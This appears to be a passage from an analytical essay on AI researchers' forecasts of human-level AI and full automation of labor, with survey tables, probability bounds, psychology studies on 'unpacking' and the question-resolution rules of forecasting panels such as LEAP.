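Surveys that use a stricter definition often don't give later dates than surveys that use a looser one, though they should. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with their own averaging method and got a 50% date of 2058 for "every task". In their own survey, the 50% date for the looser threshold of more than 90% of tasks was 2060, two years later.

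In the 2018 survey, by contrast, the same people gave dates for both thresholds, and the predicted wait was twice as long for 99% of tasks as for 90%. Someone who sees only one definition may skim it and give a date for human-level AI as they already imagine it, whereas seeing two thresholds together draws attention to the difference. None of these surveys tested this explanation.

The LEAP panel's overall date is also surprising, because it is around 2057, about 15 years after the 2042 date for HLMI in the latest ESPAI wave. It should be earlier, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would easily meet the panel's requirements for cost and range of work. Waiting for a commercial release and for the panel to agree might add a few years. The two groups contain different people, so nobody has contradicted themselves, but the gap seems to come more from their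 different views about the speed of progress than from the definitions.

Forecasts seem to depend partly on how strict the question's wording is. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. A Cybernews survey from October 2026 defined AGI much more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results for 103 researchers, of whom 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years. But AI progressed for 20 years between these surveys, so the wording can't account for the whole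 difference.

Grace and colleagues compare their results with other forecasts based on people's judgment, including 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, and 2039 from Metaculus in 2023. In the 2023 survey, the date for HLMI was 2047, close to these forecasts, but the date for FAOL was at least half a century later than any of them.

A question about jobs can produce an earlier date. Müller and Bostrom's question about professions had a median answer of 2040. However, it required only "most" professions, and all respondents answered with a year, a format that produced earlier dates in ESPAI.

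### "Every task" and "every occupation" since 2016

The first three rows of this table come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio (2026).

| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for HLMI | Wait for FAOL | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 45 | 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 37 | 142 | 3.8 |
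| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

Published figures for the same survey wave sometimes differ slightly. Portfolio lists 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2022 wave, and an appendix by Grace and colleagues lists 2138 for full automation of labor (FAOL) in the 2016 wave.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates shrank from 104 years to 56. Both dates moved closer to the present, and the wait for FAOL remained about four times as long as the wait for HLMI. The smaller gap might mean that respondents were starting to treat the two events as more alike. But if respondents think in proportions, for example by expecting the last jobs to take several times as long as the last tasks, their view of the relationship has hardly changed since 2022.

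The large movements in the FAOL date are partly noise. Only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the apparent delay from 2136 to 2164 is weak evidence that researchers became more sceptical. The drop from 2022 to 2023 is more reliable. Excluding the most extreme answers, the average wait for FAOL fell by 38 years (confidence interval 13 to 62 years) among people who answered in years.

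The two forecasts are much closer at the 10% point. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a difference of 10 years, compared with 11 in 2016 and 21 in 2022. The early part of an average curve depends mostly on people who expect fast progress, so those who expect either event soon may also expect the two close together. Most of the gap comes from the other respondents, since many of those asked about FAOL gave it almost no chance by 2100.

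### What dates for parts imply about the whole

If AI can do every task by 2040, it can fold laundry by 2040. The reverse doesn't hold, because AI might fold laundry and still fail at something else. The chance of every task by a given year therefore can't be higher than the chance of the least likely task. For n tasks, where Pᵢ(t) is the chance that task i is feasible by year t,

P(all tasks by t) ≤ min[P₁(t), P₂(t), …, Pₙ(t)]

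The same is true of dates. If surgery has a 50% chance by 2060, "every task" can't reach 50% before 2060.

The limit still allows a wide range of answers. Suppose wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper and proving a publishable theorem each have a 50% chance by 2040. The chance of all three depends on how closely the tasks are connected.

| How the three tasks are connected | Chance of each | Chance of all three |
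|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |
| A breakthrough with a 40% chance makes all three feasible, and without it each has a separate one-in-six chance | 50% | 40% |
| They are independent | 50% | 12.5% |
| All three never succeed in the same future | 50% | 0% |

If the three tasks are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. In the case with a shared breakthrough, almost all of the 40% chance comes from that breakthrough, because the three tasks are very unlikely to all succeed separately.

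Whether tasks are independent matters more as the number of tasks grows. If 39 tasks were independent, each would need about a 98% chance of being feasible for there to be an even chance that all of them were. Real tasks are not independent, since one advance in language models or robotics can make many feasible at once. Still, the date for everything should normally be later than the date for a typical task, and it could be much later without contradiction. It is therefore reasonable that in 2023 most single tasks had 50% dates within ten years while the 50% date for HLMI was 24 years away.

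The rule also applies to averages and medians. If the same people answer both questions, and each of them gives HLMI no higher a chance than surgery in each year, then the average and median chances of HLMI can't be higher than those of surgery.

The rule applies in this simple form only to definitions that include everything. Under the 2019 definition, for example, AI could reach human level without being able to do surgery, because surgery might be in the remaining 10%. The rule does apply to the Metaculus bundles, because a bundle can't be completed before the last of its four tests is passed.

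### Jobs that come after "every task"

In the 2023 results, 38 of the 39 tasks had earlier 50% dates than HLMI. The exception was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* puts this task 27 years away, three years later than HLMI.

This result doesn't necessarily break the rule. HLMI requires machines to do tasks better than human workers, and mathematicians have failed for decades to solve most of these problems. A machine could be better than every mathematician and still need many years to solve the problems. The three-year difference could also be due to chance, since there were only about 250 answers for each task.

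A less obvious difficulty is that publishable theorems, which VentureBeat puts 22 years away, come only two years before HLMI. The order is correct, but if the chance that machines can prove such theorems reaches 50% in 2045, it can be only slightly higher in 2047, when the chance of HLMI is already 50%. HLMI includes proving theorems, so in nearly every future in which machines can prove them by 2047, machines must also be able to perform surgery, wire houses and do everything else by then. That is hard to believe, given how different these kinds of work are.

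In 2023, two jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, had later 50% dates than HLMI, which is inconsistent. People already do these jobs, and both questions use the standard of "better and more cheaply", so machines that could do every task should be able to do every task in these jobs. In 2016 only AI researcher had a later date than HLMI, as the date for surgeon was 2053 and the date for HLMI was 2061. By 2023 the HLMI date had become much earlier, while the surgeon date had become later.

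The raw answers from 2016 show the same pattern, so curve fitting is not the cause. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. These people gave a median chance of only 10% that AI researchers would be fully automatable within 50 years, even though HLMI would include AI research and the period was ten years longer.

#### Different people, different questions

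These results don't show that any individual gave contradictory answers, because separate groups answered the HLMI and occupation questions. If optimists had happened to get the HLMI questions and pessimists the occupation questions, the combined results could have broken the rule even if every person was consistent.

But random assignment makes such a split very unlikely in groups as large as those of 2023, so the HLMI group's answers are a good estimate of what the occupation group would have said about HLMI, and the occupation group's answers are a good estimate of what the HLMI group would have said about occupations. If people's answers to both questions would break the rule on average, some of those people would break it individually, assuming they read the definitions literally.

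Respondents may not have read the questions literally. Someone might think of "every task" as a long list of separate skills and of "surgeon" as a person responsible for a patient, and could reasonably give the job a later date. The assumption that science continues undisrupted also applies only to the HLMI question, so the probabilities are not strictly comparable. The HLMI date may be too early, the job dates may be too late, or both, and the results don't show which. Respondents who saw the two questions together might notice the conflict and change one of their answers.

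The dates conflict when we compare answers about tasks with answers about jobs, but they are more consistent within each group of questions. The tasks come before HLMI, apart from the open problem in mathematics, and all four jobs come before FAOL. Between 2022 and 2023, the average wait for the job that respondents named as among the last to become automatable fell by about 32 years, and the wait for FAOL fell by about 38, again excluding the most extreme answers. The uncertainty is large, but the similar changes suggest that people connect FAOL with the hardest job they can think of.

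#### Tasks and HLMI in one person's answers

Each respondent in Zhang and colleagues' main sample forecast both human-level machine intelligence and three milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. The study found no statistically significant correlation between the two kinds of forecast, although we would expect people who give early dates for the milestones to give an early date for human-level machine intelligence too.

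The forecasts may still be related, because each milestone had only about 37 answers, too few to detect a modest connection reliably. A strong connection should probably have been visible, though. The two kinds of forecast also changed differently over time. Researchers in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, but almost the same date for human-level machine intelligence.

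If respondents form their views about HLMI separately from their views about particular tasks, a run of early successes on the tasks won't necessarily change their views about HLMI. We also can't use the task forecasts to work out what they should have said about HLMI.

### Extrapolating from one's own subfield

Grace and colleagues have a third way of estimating when AI will reach human level without asking respondents for a date. Each respondent says which area of AI they have worked in longest, such as speech recognition or reinforcement learning, and for how long. They then estimate how much of the distance to human-level ability the area has covered since they started.

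Suppose someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the area has covered a quarter of the distance. At the same speed, the whole distance takes 5 ÷ 0.25, or 20 years. Five of those have passed, so 15 remain. In general, someone who has worked for T years and seen a fraction p of the distance covered should expect a further wait of

T · (1 − p) / p

In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far below the 93 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

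The true projection may be even shorter, because the calculation assumes that progress happens at a constant speed. Most respondents (60%) thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while 17% thought it had been faster in the first half. The formula Grace and colleagues print, time divided by the fraction of progress, also gives the total number of years, including those already past. If they did not subtract the past years in a later step, the remaining wait would be about five years shorter than calculated for a typical respondent, since the median time in an area was five years.

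An advantage of this method is that researchers answer about work they know well, so they don't have to imagine every human task or judge what surgeons do. But they still have to decide what human-level ability means in their area. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, a training method with no obvious human equivalent, whereas a speech recogniser can be compared with a human listener. The estimated fraction can also greatly change the forecast. If the researcher with five years' experience had said 10% instead of 25%, the remaining wait would be 45 years instead of 15.

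It is also unclear how many areas must reach human level before AI can do everything. Grace and colleagues point out that some areas are alternative methods, and that a few very successful ones might be enough. Respondents' areas may also leave out tasks that very few AI researchers study. Grace and colleagues argue that it would still be surprising if most researchers expected their own area to reach human level much earlier or much later than AI as a whole.

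A much earlier date for the typical area would be less surprising if a few areas lagged far behind. The median projection was 19 years, so about half were longer, and if AI needs all of those areas, the date for everything depends on the slowest. The projections fit the HLMI forecast well if the areas advance together, but a long delay in one area, such as robotics, would make the date for everything much later without changing the median.

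## Why naming the parts first may change the forecast for the whole

AI Impacts designed the HLMI and FAOL questions as two ways to elicit nearly the same forecast. In the 2022 questionnaire, the block of questions ending with FAOL had the working title "HLMI via jobs", and its definition of FAOL even calls an occupation a "task". Yet respondents asked about jobs give a much later date than those asked about HLMI, possibly because they have to think about particular jobs first.

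### The two sequences

Respondents on the HLMI route read the definition, are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and then give three numbers. The only example of a task they see is jury service, which they are told to ignore.

The FAOL route has five steps:

1. Respondents read what it means for an occupation to be "fully automatable".
2. They give three numbers for each of four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
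3. They write down an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to become fully automatable.
4. They give three numbers for that occupation.
5. They read that full automation of labor means all occupations are fully automatable, and give three numbers for that.

By the last step, respondents have given 15 numbers about five jobs, one of which they chose for its difficulty. This block of questions doesn't include an instruction to assume that science continues without disruption.

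The 2016 results from AI Impacts include the median answer at each step. The two columns show the two answer formats, each answered by different people.

| Question, in the order respondents saw it | Median years to a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Respondent's own choice of a late occupation | 100 | 0% |
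| All occupations (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% |
| All tasks (HLMI), asked of a separate group | 40 | 10% |

(The paper on the 2016 survey gives 100 years for FAOL, not 90.)

The two groups' median chances within 20 years differ by a factor of a thousand. Random assignment already makes this comparison an experiment, but the blocks differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from it how much each difference contributes to the gap.

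### Checking the explanations against existing answers

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but in the January 2024 preprint of their paper they listed four possibilities:

- Respondents expect a major disruption to science.
- Thinking through particular jobs changes their expectations.
- They count physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks.
- They answer the FAOL question about adoption, despite the instructions.

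The journal version keeps only the first two as differences between the questions, and adds that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. According to Portfolio, the cause was still unclear after the 2024 wave.

The most detailed discussion is a LessWrong essay, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys but was not deeply involved in them. The writer finds none of the explanations fully satisfactory and thinks several may each be partly right. Nobody has tested them by varying one factor at a time, but the published answers are strong evidence against some of them.

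#### Disruption to science

Suppose HLMI and FAOL were the same event, and respondents gave FAOL a later date only because they feared a disruption. Then for any year t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption)

With the 2016 medians for 20 years, this becomes 0.01% ≥ P(no disruption) × 10%, so the chance of 20 undisrupted years would have to be one in a thousand or less. The formula need not hold exactly for medians from two groups, but this result is too extreme to believe. The people who gave FAOL a 0.01% chance within 20 years also gave truck driving a 75% chance, without being told to assume that science would continue, so they can hardly have thought a collapse of research was almost certain.

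The LessWrong writer also doubts this explanation, because nuclear war, catastrophic climate change and a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 are not likely enough within the period to explain the gap, and most respondents probably didn't read the questions closely enough to notice that the instruction was missing. The instruction may still account for a few years of the gap.

#### Adoption instead of feasibility

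"Full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens to an economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sounds like a property of a machine. The wording of the questions adds to this impression, since respondents who give probabilities estimate the chance that HLMI "exists" by a certain date, but the chance that full automation of labor "will happen".

If this were the whole explanation, respondents would be predicting more than 50 years in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply while employers went on hiring people. Some may believe that. But the name can't be the main cause, because the late forecasts appear before it does. In 2016 the median respondent put an even chance for their own late occupation 100 years away, and the questionnaire introduces "full automation of labor" only after that answer. The request for a late occupation also comes with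 a second reminder to consider feasibility and not adoption. (Some people may have read ahead or ignored both reminders.)

#### Physical work

AI Impacts tests its questions by having trial respondents say aloud what they think the questions mean. Grace and colleagues' suggestion about physical work comes partly from this testing, so a few people may have understood "every task" as every mental task.

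The difficulty of automating manual work probably explains little of the gap. AI research is mostly desk work, yet in 2016 the median chance of automating it within 20 years was 1%, against 10% for all tasks. The occupations that respondents in 2023 named as likely to be automated late were mostly not manual either. After computing, science and healthcare, the most common categories were management, with 49 answers, and arts, entertainment, sports and media, with 39. If respondents had thought manual work was the main obstacle, construction and repair should have been near the top.

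#### Narrow tasks and broad responsibilities

A task may sound like something with clear instructions and a definite end, while a job also includes vague duties such as noticing that a project is going wrong. Someone who understands the words this way could expect machines to do every task decades before they can do every job. The LessWrong writer's best guess is that the gap between the two forecasts is related to what people think a task is.

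This explanation fits the published answers better than the one about physical work. It would account for the late dates for AI researchers and managers, whose duties are hard to specify, and for the early dates for truck drivers. However, it is harder to refute, since almost any job with a late date can be described as vague.

After both blocks of the questionnaire, AI Impacts invites respondents to comment on how they interpreted the questions and which considerations mattered to their answers. If many people in the HLMI group wrote that they were thinking of well-defined tasks, that would support this explanation more directly than any comparison of dates. But the comments are optional, and people who misread a question may not know they did.

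#### A hard case first, or an earlier number

In 2016 the median answers for full automation of labor (FAOL) were nearly the same as those for the occupation each respondent had named as likely to be among the last automated. For both, the median was 50 years to a 10% chance and 200 years to a 90% chance. The median chance within 50 years was 3% for FAOL and 3.5% for the named occupation.

One interpretation is that step 3 makes people look for the hardest job they can think of, and they correctly reason that "all occupations" can't come before it. People in the HLMI group have the same reason to look for the hardest task, but nobody tells them to. If they think of a few ordinary tasks instead, their dates will be too early by their own standards. This would also explain how the job of AI researcher could get a later date than HLMI, because the HLMI group may never have considered whether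 a machine could do AI research.

The other interpretation is anchoring. A respondent who has just typed 100 years for one job may stay near 100 for the next question without much thought. This could explain why the last two answers are so similar, but not where the 100 came from. The median waits for the four named jobs were 10, 30, 13.5 and 50 years, an average of about 26. If people had anchored on those, they should have given an earlier date for the late occupation they chose themselves.

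We can't tell from the similarity which interpretation is right, since a careful person and an anchored person would both give nearly the same answer twice. The FAOL median of 90 years is slightly too early, because occupations can't all be automatable until each one is, so at least some respondents were not following the logic exactly.

#### Unreliable answers in general

The LessWrong writer also considers whether AI researchers have no consistent picture of the future. Changing the answer format shifts the forecasts by about 20 years, which supports this, but the gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. Carelessness alone also doesn't explain why FAOL comes later in every wave.

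The writer warns that the survey was not designed to measure expectations after 2100. People who answer in probabilities give none beyond 50 years, so any later date for them is extrapolated from a fitted curve. Extrapolation helps explain why the FAOL date moves so much between waves. It can't have created the gap between FAOL and HLMI, because people who answered directly in years put FAOL 90 years away and HLMI 40.

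A reader commenting on the essay suggests that some respondents give late dates for FAOL to avoid admitting that AI might take over. Full automation would include the jobs of managers and political leaders, and people who think of AI as a controllable tool may resist that conclusion. But "every task" also includes managing and governing, so the explanation works only if respondents notice this when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks.

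### Psychological experiments on naming parts

Psychologists have studied what happens when people see the parts of an event before, or instead of, the whole. They call naming the parts "unpacking."

#### Ways for something to happen

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an influential account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

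P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support. Unpacking a description usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid.

In one study, undergraduates estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%. Judging accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately raised the total for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%. The true figures were about 92% and 8%, so judging the parts separately made the estimate more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones.

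Unpacking can also lower a probability. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that people put the probability of death from "disease" at about 55%. The estimate was only about 40% for "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", which covers the same deaths. It did not fall when the examples were common ones, such as heart disease and cancer. The researchers' explanation is that atypical examples draw attention to weak cases and away from the strong ones people would otherwise have thought of.

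The probability people assign to a category can also depend on how many categories are listed. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, such as one half with two categories or one sixth with six, and then adjust too little. They found this bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

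#### Requirements that must all be met

In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), participants chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet was a single draw from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another required seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble going back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was slightly lower:

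0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

The usual explanation is that people start from the 90% chance of one success and don't reduce it enough for the other six. An AI researcher could make the same mistake with "every task" by starting from the high chance that a machine can do a typical task. But the participants overestimated the chance of winning the whole bet even though they could see all its parts, so naming the parts isn't always enough to correct the error.

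*If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (Kruger and Evans, 2004) reports five experiments in which people estimated how long they would take to finish jobs such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. Those who first considered the separate steps gave longer estimates. Where the researchers could compare estimates with actual times, the longer estimates were also more accurate. Considering the steps made more difference for jobs with many parts.

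This is the closest of these studies to a forecast in years, but there is an important difference. The time for a shopping trip is roughly the sum of its steps, so any forgotten step makes the trip longer. Laboratories can work on many occupations at once, so the wait for all of them is the longest single wait:

T(all) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If someone is already thinking of surgery, mentioning truck driving should not change the date by which they expect all jobs to be automated. Only a job harder to automate than those they were already considering should make that date later.

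### Why the direction can differ

A death from disease can happen in many ways, any one of which is enough. Naming more of them tends to make the event seem more likely, at least if the examples are typical. "Every occupation is automatable" is the opposite kind of event, because one occupation that can't be automated is enough to prevent it.

Support theory can cover both kinds. The alternative to FAOL is that at least one occupation still needs people, and this can happen in many ways: surgeons might still be needed, or AI researchers, or judges. Naming difficult jobs may therefore add support to the alternative. Suppose that FAOL by 2100 and its alternative each start with a support of 1, which gives FAOL a probability of 50%. If thinking about surgeons and researchers raises the support for the alternative to 3, the probability of FAOL falls to

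1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

The result from Sloman and colleagues suggests that the choice of jobs matters. If the list contained only jobs that machines could almost do already, the alternative to full automation might seem weaker, and respondents might give FAOL an earlier date. The FAOL sequence includes both these jobs and harder ones, but it puts the hard job that respondents name themselves immediately before the final question.

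Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas found a similar pattern in time estimates in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (2014). Naming atypical parts that take a long time made people's estimates for the whole task longer, and naming atypical quick parts made them shorter.

Fox and Clemen's result is harder to apply because AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents to divide 100% among the jobs that might still need people. If respondents did divide "some job still needs people" into five possible jobs, they might start by giving FAOL one sixth instead of one half. The fixed-years format does divide the future into periods, but it uses four for both HLMI and FAOL, so this division can't explain why one has a later date than the other.

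### Which effects appear in AI surveys

ESPAI has not shown that unpacking caused the later FAOL forecasts. The experiments above used causes of death, marbles, everyday chores and other subjects, and nobody has shown in a survey of AI researchers that listing tasks or jobs changes the forecast for all tasks or jobs. It is a reasonable guess that unpacking affects FAOL forecasts too, since people forecasting AI have less to go on than people estimating their own shopping time.

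Grace and colleagues describe a randomised 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Those who first saw example odds of other rare events gave answers that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. This shows that material placed before a question about AI can change the answers enormously. But the examples were odds of other events, not parts of the catastrophe, and AI researchers may be less easily influenced than college graduates.

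The second comparison, from ESPAI itself, found no effect. In 2023, the 1,329 respondents who answered a question about the priority of AI safety research all saw four examples of such research, and a random half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were practically the same. This is weak evidence against an unpacking effect in forecasts, because the question was about priorities, not probabilities, and one more example probably adds little when people already have four.

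### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would keep the definition the same and change one thing at a time. All respondents would estimate when unaided machines could do all human work better and more cheaply than people, given the same instruction about feasibility and the same assumption that science continues undisrupted. Half would see the word "task" and the other half would see "occupation".

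Each half would then divide at random into five groups:

- one with no list
- one that reads a list of easy items, such as transcribing interviews
- one that reads a list of hard items, such as performing surgery and running an AI research project
- one that reads the hard items and also gives a date for each
- one that names the hardest item it can think of

Both lists should describe the same work, for example "performing surgery" in one and "surgeon" in the other, so that they differ only in whether the work appears as a task or a job.

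| Comparison | Result that would matter | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "Task" and "occupation", both without a list | Later dates for occupations | People understand the two words differently |
| No list and hard items | Later dates with the list | People overlook hard cases unless something reminds them |
| No list and easy items | Earlier dates with the list | People treat the examples as typical of the whole |
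| Reading hard items and dating them | Later dates after dating | Earlier answers act as anchors, or dating makes people think harder |
| Hard items supplied and own hardest item | Later dates after choosing one's own | The search for a hard case has an effect of its own |

Another group could settle the ambiguity in the fourth comparison by first estimating the date of an unrelated event far in the future, such as the first human journey to another star. If this also made the forecast for all human work later, the effect would come from giving a late date first, because the journey is not part of that work. Two more groups could test the remaining explanations. One would read the question without the sentence about undisrupted science, and the other would read it with the event named "full automation of labor".

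The ten main groups would fit into one survey wave. If answers in years varied as widely as they did in 2023, about 120 people per group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a list that made the typical wait 50% longer. That is about 1,200 people in total, fewer than in the 2024 wave, but all of them would have to answer in years.

If the list of hard tasks did lead people to forecast later dates, we would know one cause of the gap but not which date is more accurate. Reminding people of surgery could correct an oversight, or it could make them dwell on obstacles and become too pessimistic, just as unpacking made the students' estimates of unnatural deaths less accurate.

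The LessWrong writer suggests asking some people about both HLMI and FAOL to see whether individuals hold conflicting views. The first answer would probably influence the second, so AI Impacts would have to randomise the order and compare only the first answer with earlier waves. The writer also considers adding detail to the definition of "task", but expects most people would not read it carefully.

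The essay also proposes checking whether people who received harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The writer assumes that respondents see four of the 39 tasks before the HLMI question, but in the 2022 questionnaire HLMI is in the first of seven parts and the tasks are in the fifth. The tasks therefore can't have influenced the HLMI answers, so this analysis of the 2022 data would not reveal an effect of examples.

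AI Impacts could easily test this proposal in a future wave by putting the task questions before the HLMI question for a random half of respondents. With tasks assigned at random, some people would see mostly easy ones, and others would see harder ones such as proving publishable theorems or wiring a house. If the examples affect forecasts, HLMI dates should depend on task difficulty only in the half that sees the tasks first.

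## Who decides that a milestone has been reached

AI Impacts doesn't name anyone to decide when one of its survey tasks has become feasible. Forecasting websites and some expert panels publish a resolution rule before anyone answers, stating what evidence will settle the question. Their respondents then forecast how the question will resolve, which can differ from what they believe about AI.

### Answering with and without a judge

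ESPAI respondents apply their own standards. Someone given the school essay task estimates when a machine's essays would meet those standards, and doesn't have to guess what an official grader would think. But anyone who later checks the forecast must choose a standard, which may differ from the one the respondent had in mind.

The lack of a judge also matters for tasks that machines may already have done, which Grace and colleagues kept in the later waves. Neither answer format fits a task that is already feasible. In the fixed-years format, the earliest date is usually ten years away, so a respondent who thinks the task is done and one who is certain it will take nine years both give a 100% chance. In the fixed-probabilities format, a respondent could answer zero years three times, but a gamma curve can only approximate that belief because it always starts at a probability of zero on the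 day of the survey.

Asking when machines will be able to do something implies that they can't do it yet. A respondent who thinks chatbots already write good school essays may conclude that the question is about better essays, and give a later date. This is conjecture, but AI Impacts could test it by giving a random half of respondents an "already feasible" option.

Questions on the forecasting website Metaculus have a threshold and a deadline. *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) was about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In March 2025, 14 forecasters gave an 18% chance that a model would reach 40% before 15 May, and the question resolved as "No" the day after the deadline.

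A clear outcome makes it possible to score forecasters, but it also requires them to predict whether someone will test a good enough model in time. Two forecasters who disagree about AI can therefore give the same answer. One might have reached 18% by putting the chance of a good enough model at 30%, and the chance of someone then testing it in time at 60%. Another might have been sure that someone would run the test, and put the chance of a good enough model at 18%.

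### How LEAP resolves its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP partly to find out whose forecasts are accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 who work on AI policy. The Institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.

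The surveys have run monthly since June 2025. In the first three, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations that averaged 92 words. For many quantities, they give a range as well as a single figure. The median expert, for example, expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

Many questions depend on a number from a named source. For example, the panel's forecast for private investment in AI is a forecast of the figure that the website Our World in Data will publish. By the website's own account, its figures probably underestimate the total. The forecast can still be scored if the counting method stays the same, but readers shouldn't take it as an estimate of all investment.

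The figures in a source can also change. Experts forecasting the share of work hours saw a baseline of 2% from a working paper, but a later version of that paper gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Their median forecast of 18% was nine times the first figure but only about four times the second, so experts who reasoned in multiples of the baseline might have answered differently if they had seen the newer figure.

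For questions that no published number can settle, such as the one about AGI, the Institute plans to ask the panelists themselves.

### The 23% forecast of rapid progress

In the first survey, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

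The experts predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030. Their average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. In the paper's first version, Murphy and colleagues reported these predicted vote shares as probabilities, with a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out this mismatch in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

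An imaginary respondent who puts a 20% chance on rapid progress illustrates the difference. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't.

| What she takes the question to mean | Her answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress will be rapid | 20% |
| The chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 20% |
| The share who will choose "rapid", averaged over both outcomes | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% |
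| The share who will choose "rapid" in the likelier outcome | 10% |

Another respondent might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 26% of the panel to call it rapid, so he would also answer 26%.

It is possible to work back from a share to a probability only with assumptions about the panel. If s is the predicted share, a the share who would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and b the share who would choose it otherwise, the implied chance of rapid progress is

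p = (s − b) / (a − b)

Using the reported 23% and the example's 90% and 10%, p is about 16%. With the same 23%, p is about 29% if only 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would choose "rapid" without it.

The Institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. The new wording matches the question, but it can't fix the answers, because nobody knows how many respondents gave a probability instead of a share. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question. The scenario descriptions run to three and a half pages, so respondents could easily have forgotten the exact question by the end.

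Panelists choose which of the three scenarios "fits best", so a panelist might still choose "rapid" if AI in 2030 outperforms every software engineer but has not cured any cancers. The chance that a scenario fits best is therefore higher than the chance that everything in it happens.

Bouchard originally objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, which might lead respondents to expect more of it than they otherwise would. Murphy and colleagues describe the same scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", so careful readers disagree about how far it is from the present. The Institute didn't give any respondents a version with a slower scenario, so we can't tell whether the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

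The Institute has good reasons for involving the panel. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question about the future with no agreed answer to score forecasts against. The Institute also trusts the panel's collective view more than any one member's. The scenario question was one of 18 in the first three surveys, so the mistake does not affect most of the results.

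The simplest fix would be to ask respondents for both their own probability for each scenario and the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. The Institute could score the second probability without having to treat it as the respondent's own view.

The panel may also have changed by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters, out of roughly 400 on the panel, completed both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later. If people who are excited about AI are more likely to stay, more of the remaining judges may choose "rapid", and a careful forecaster would allow for that.

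### When a benchmark is the judge

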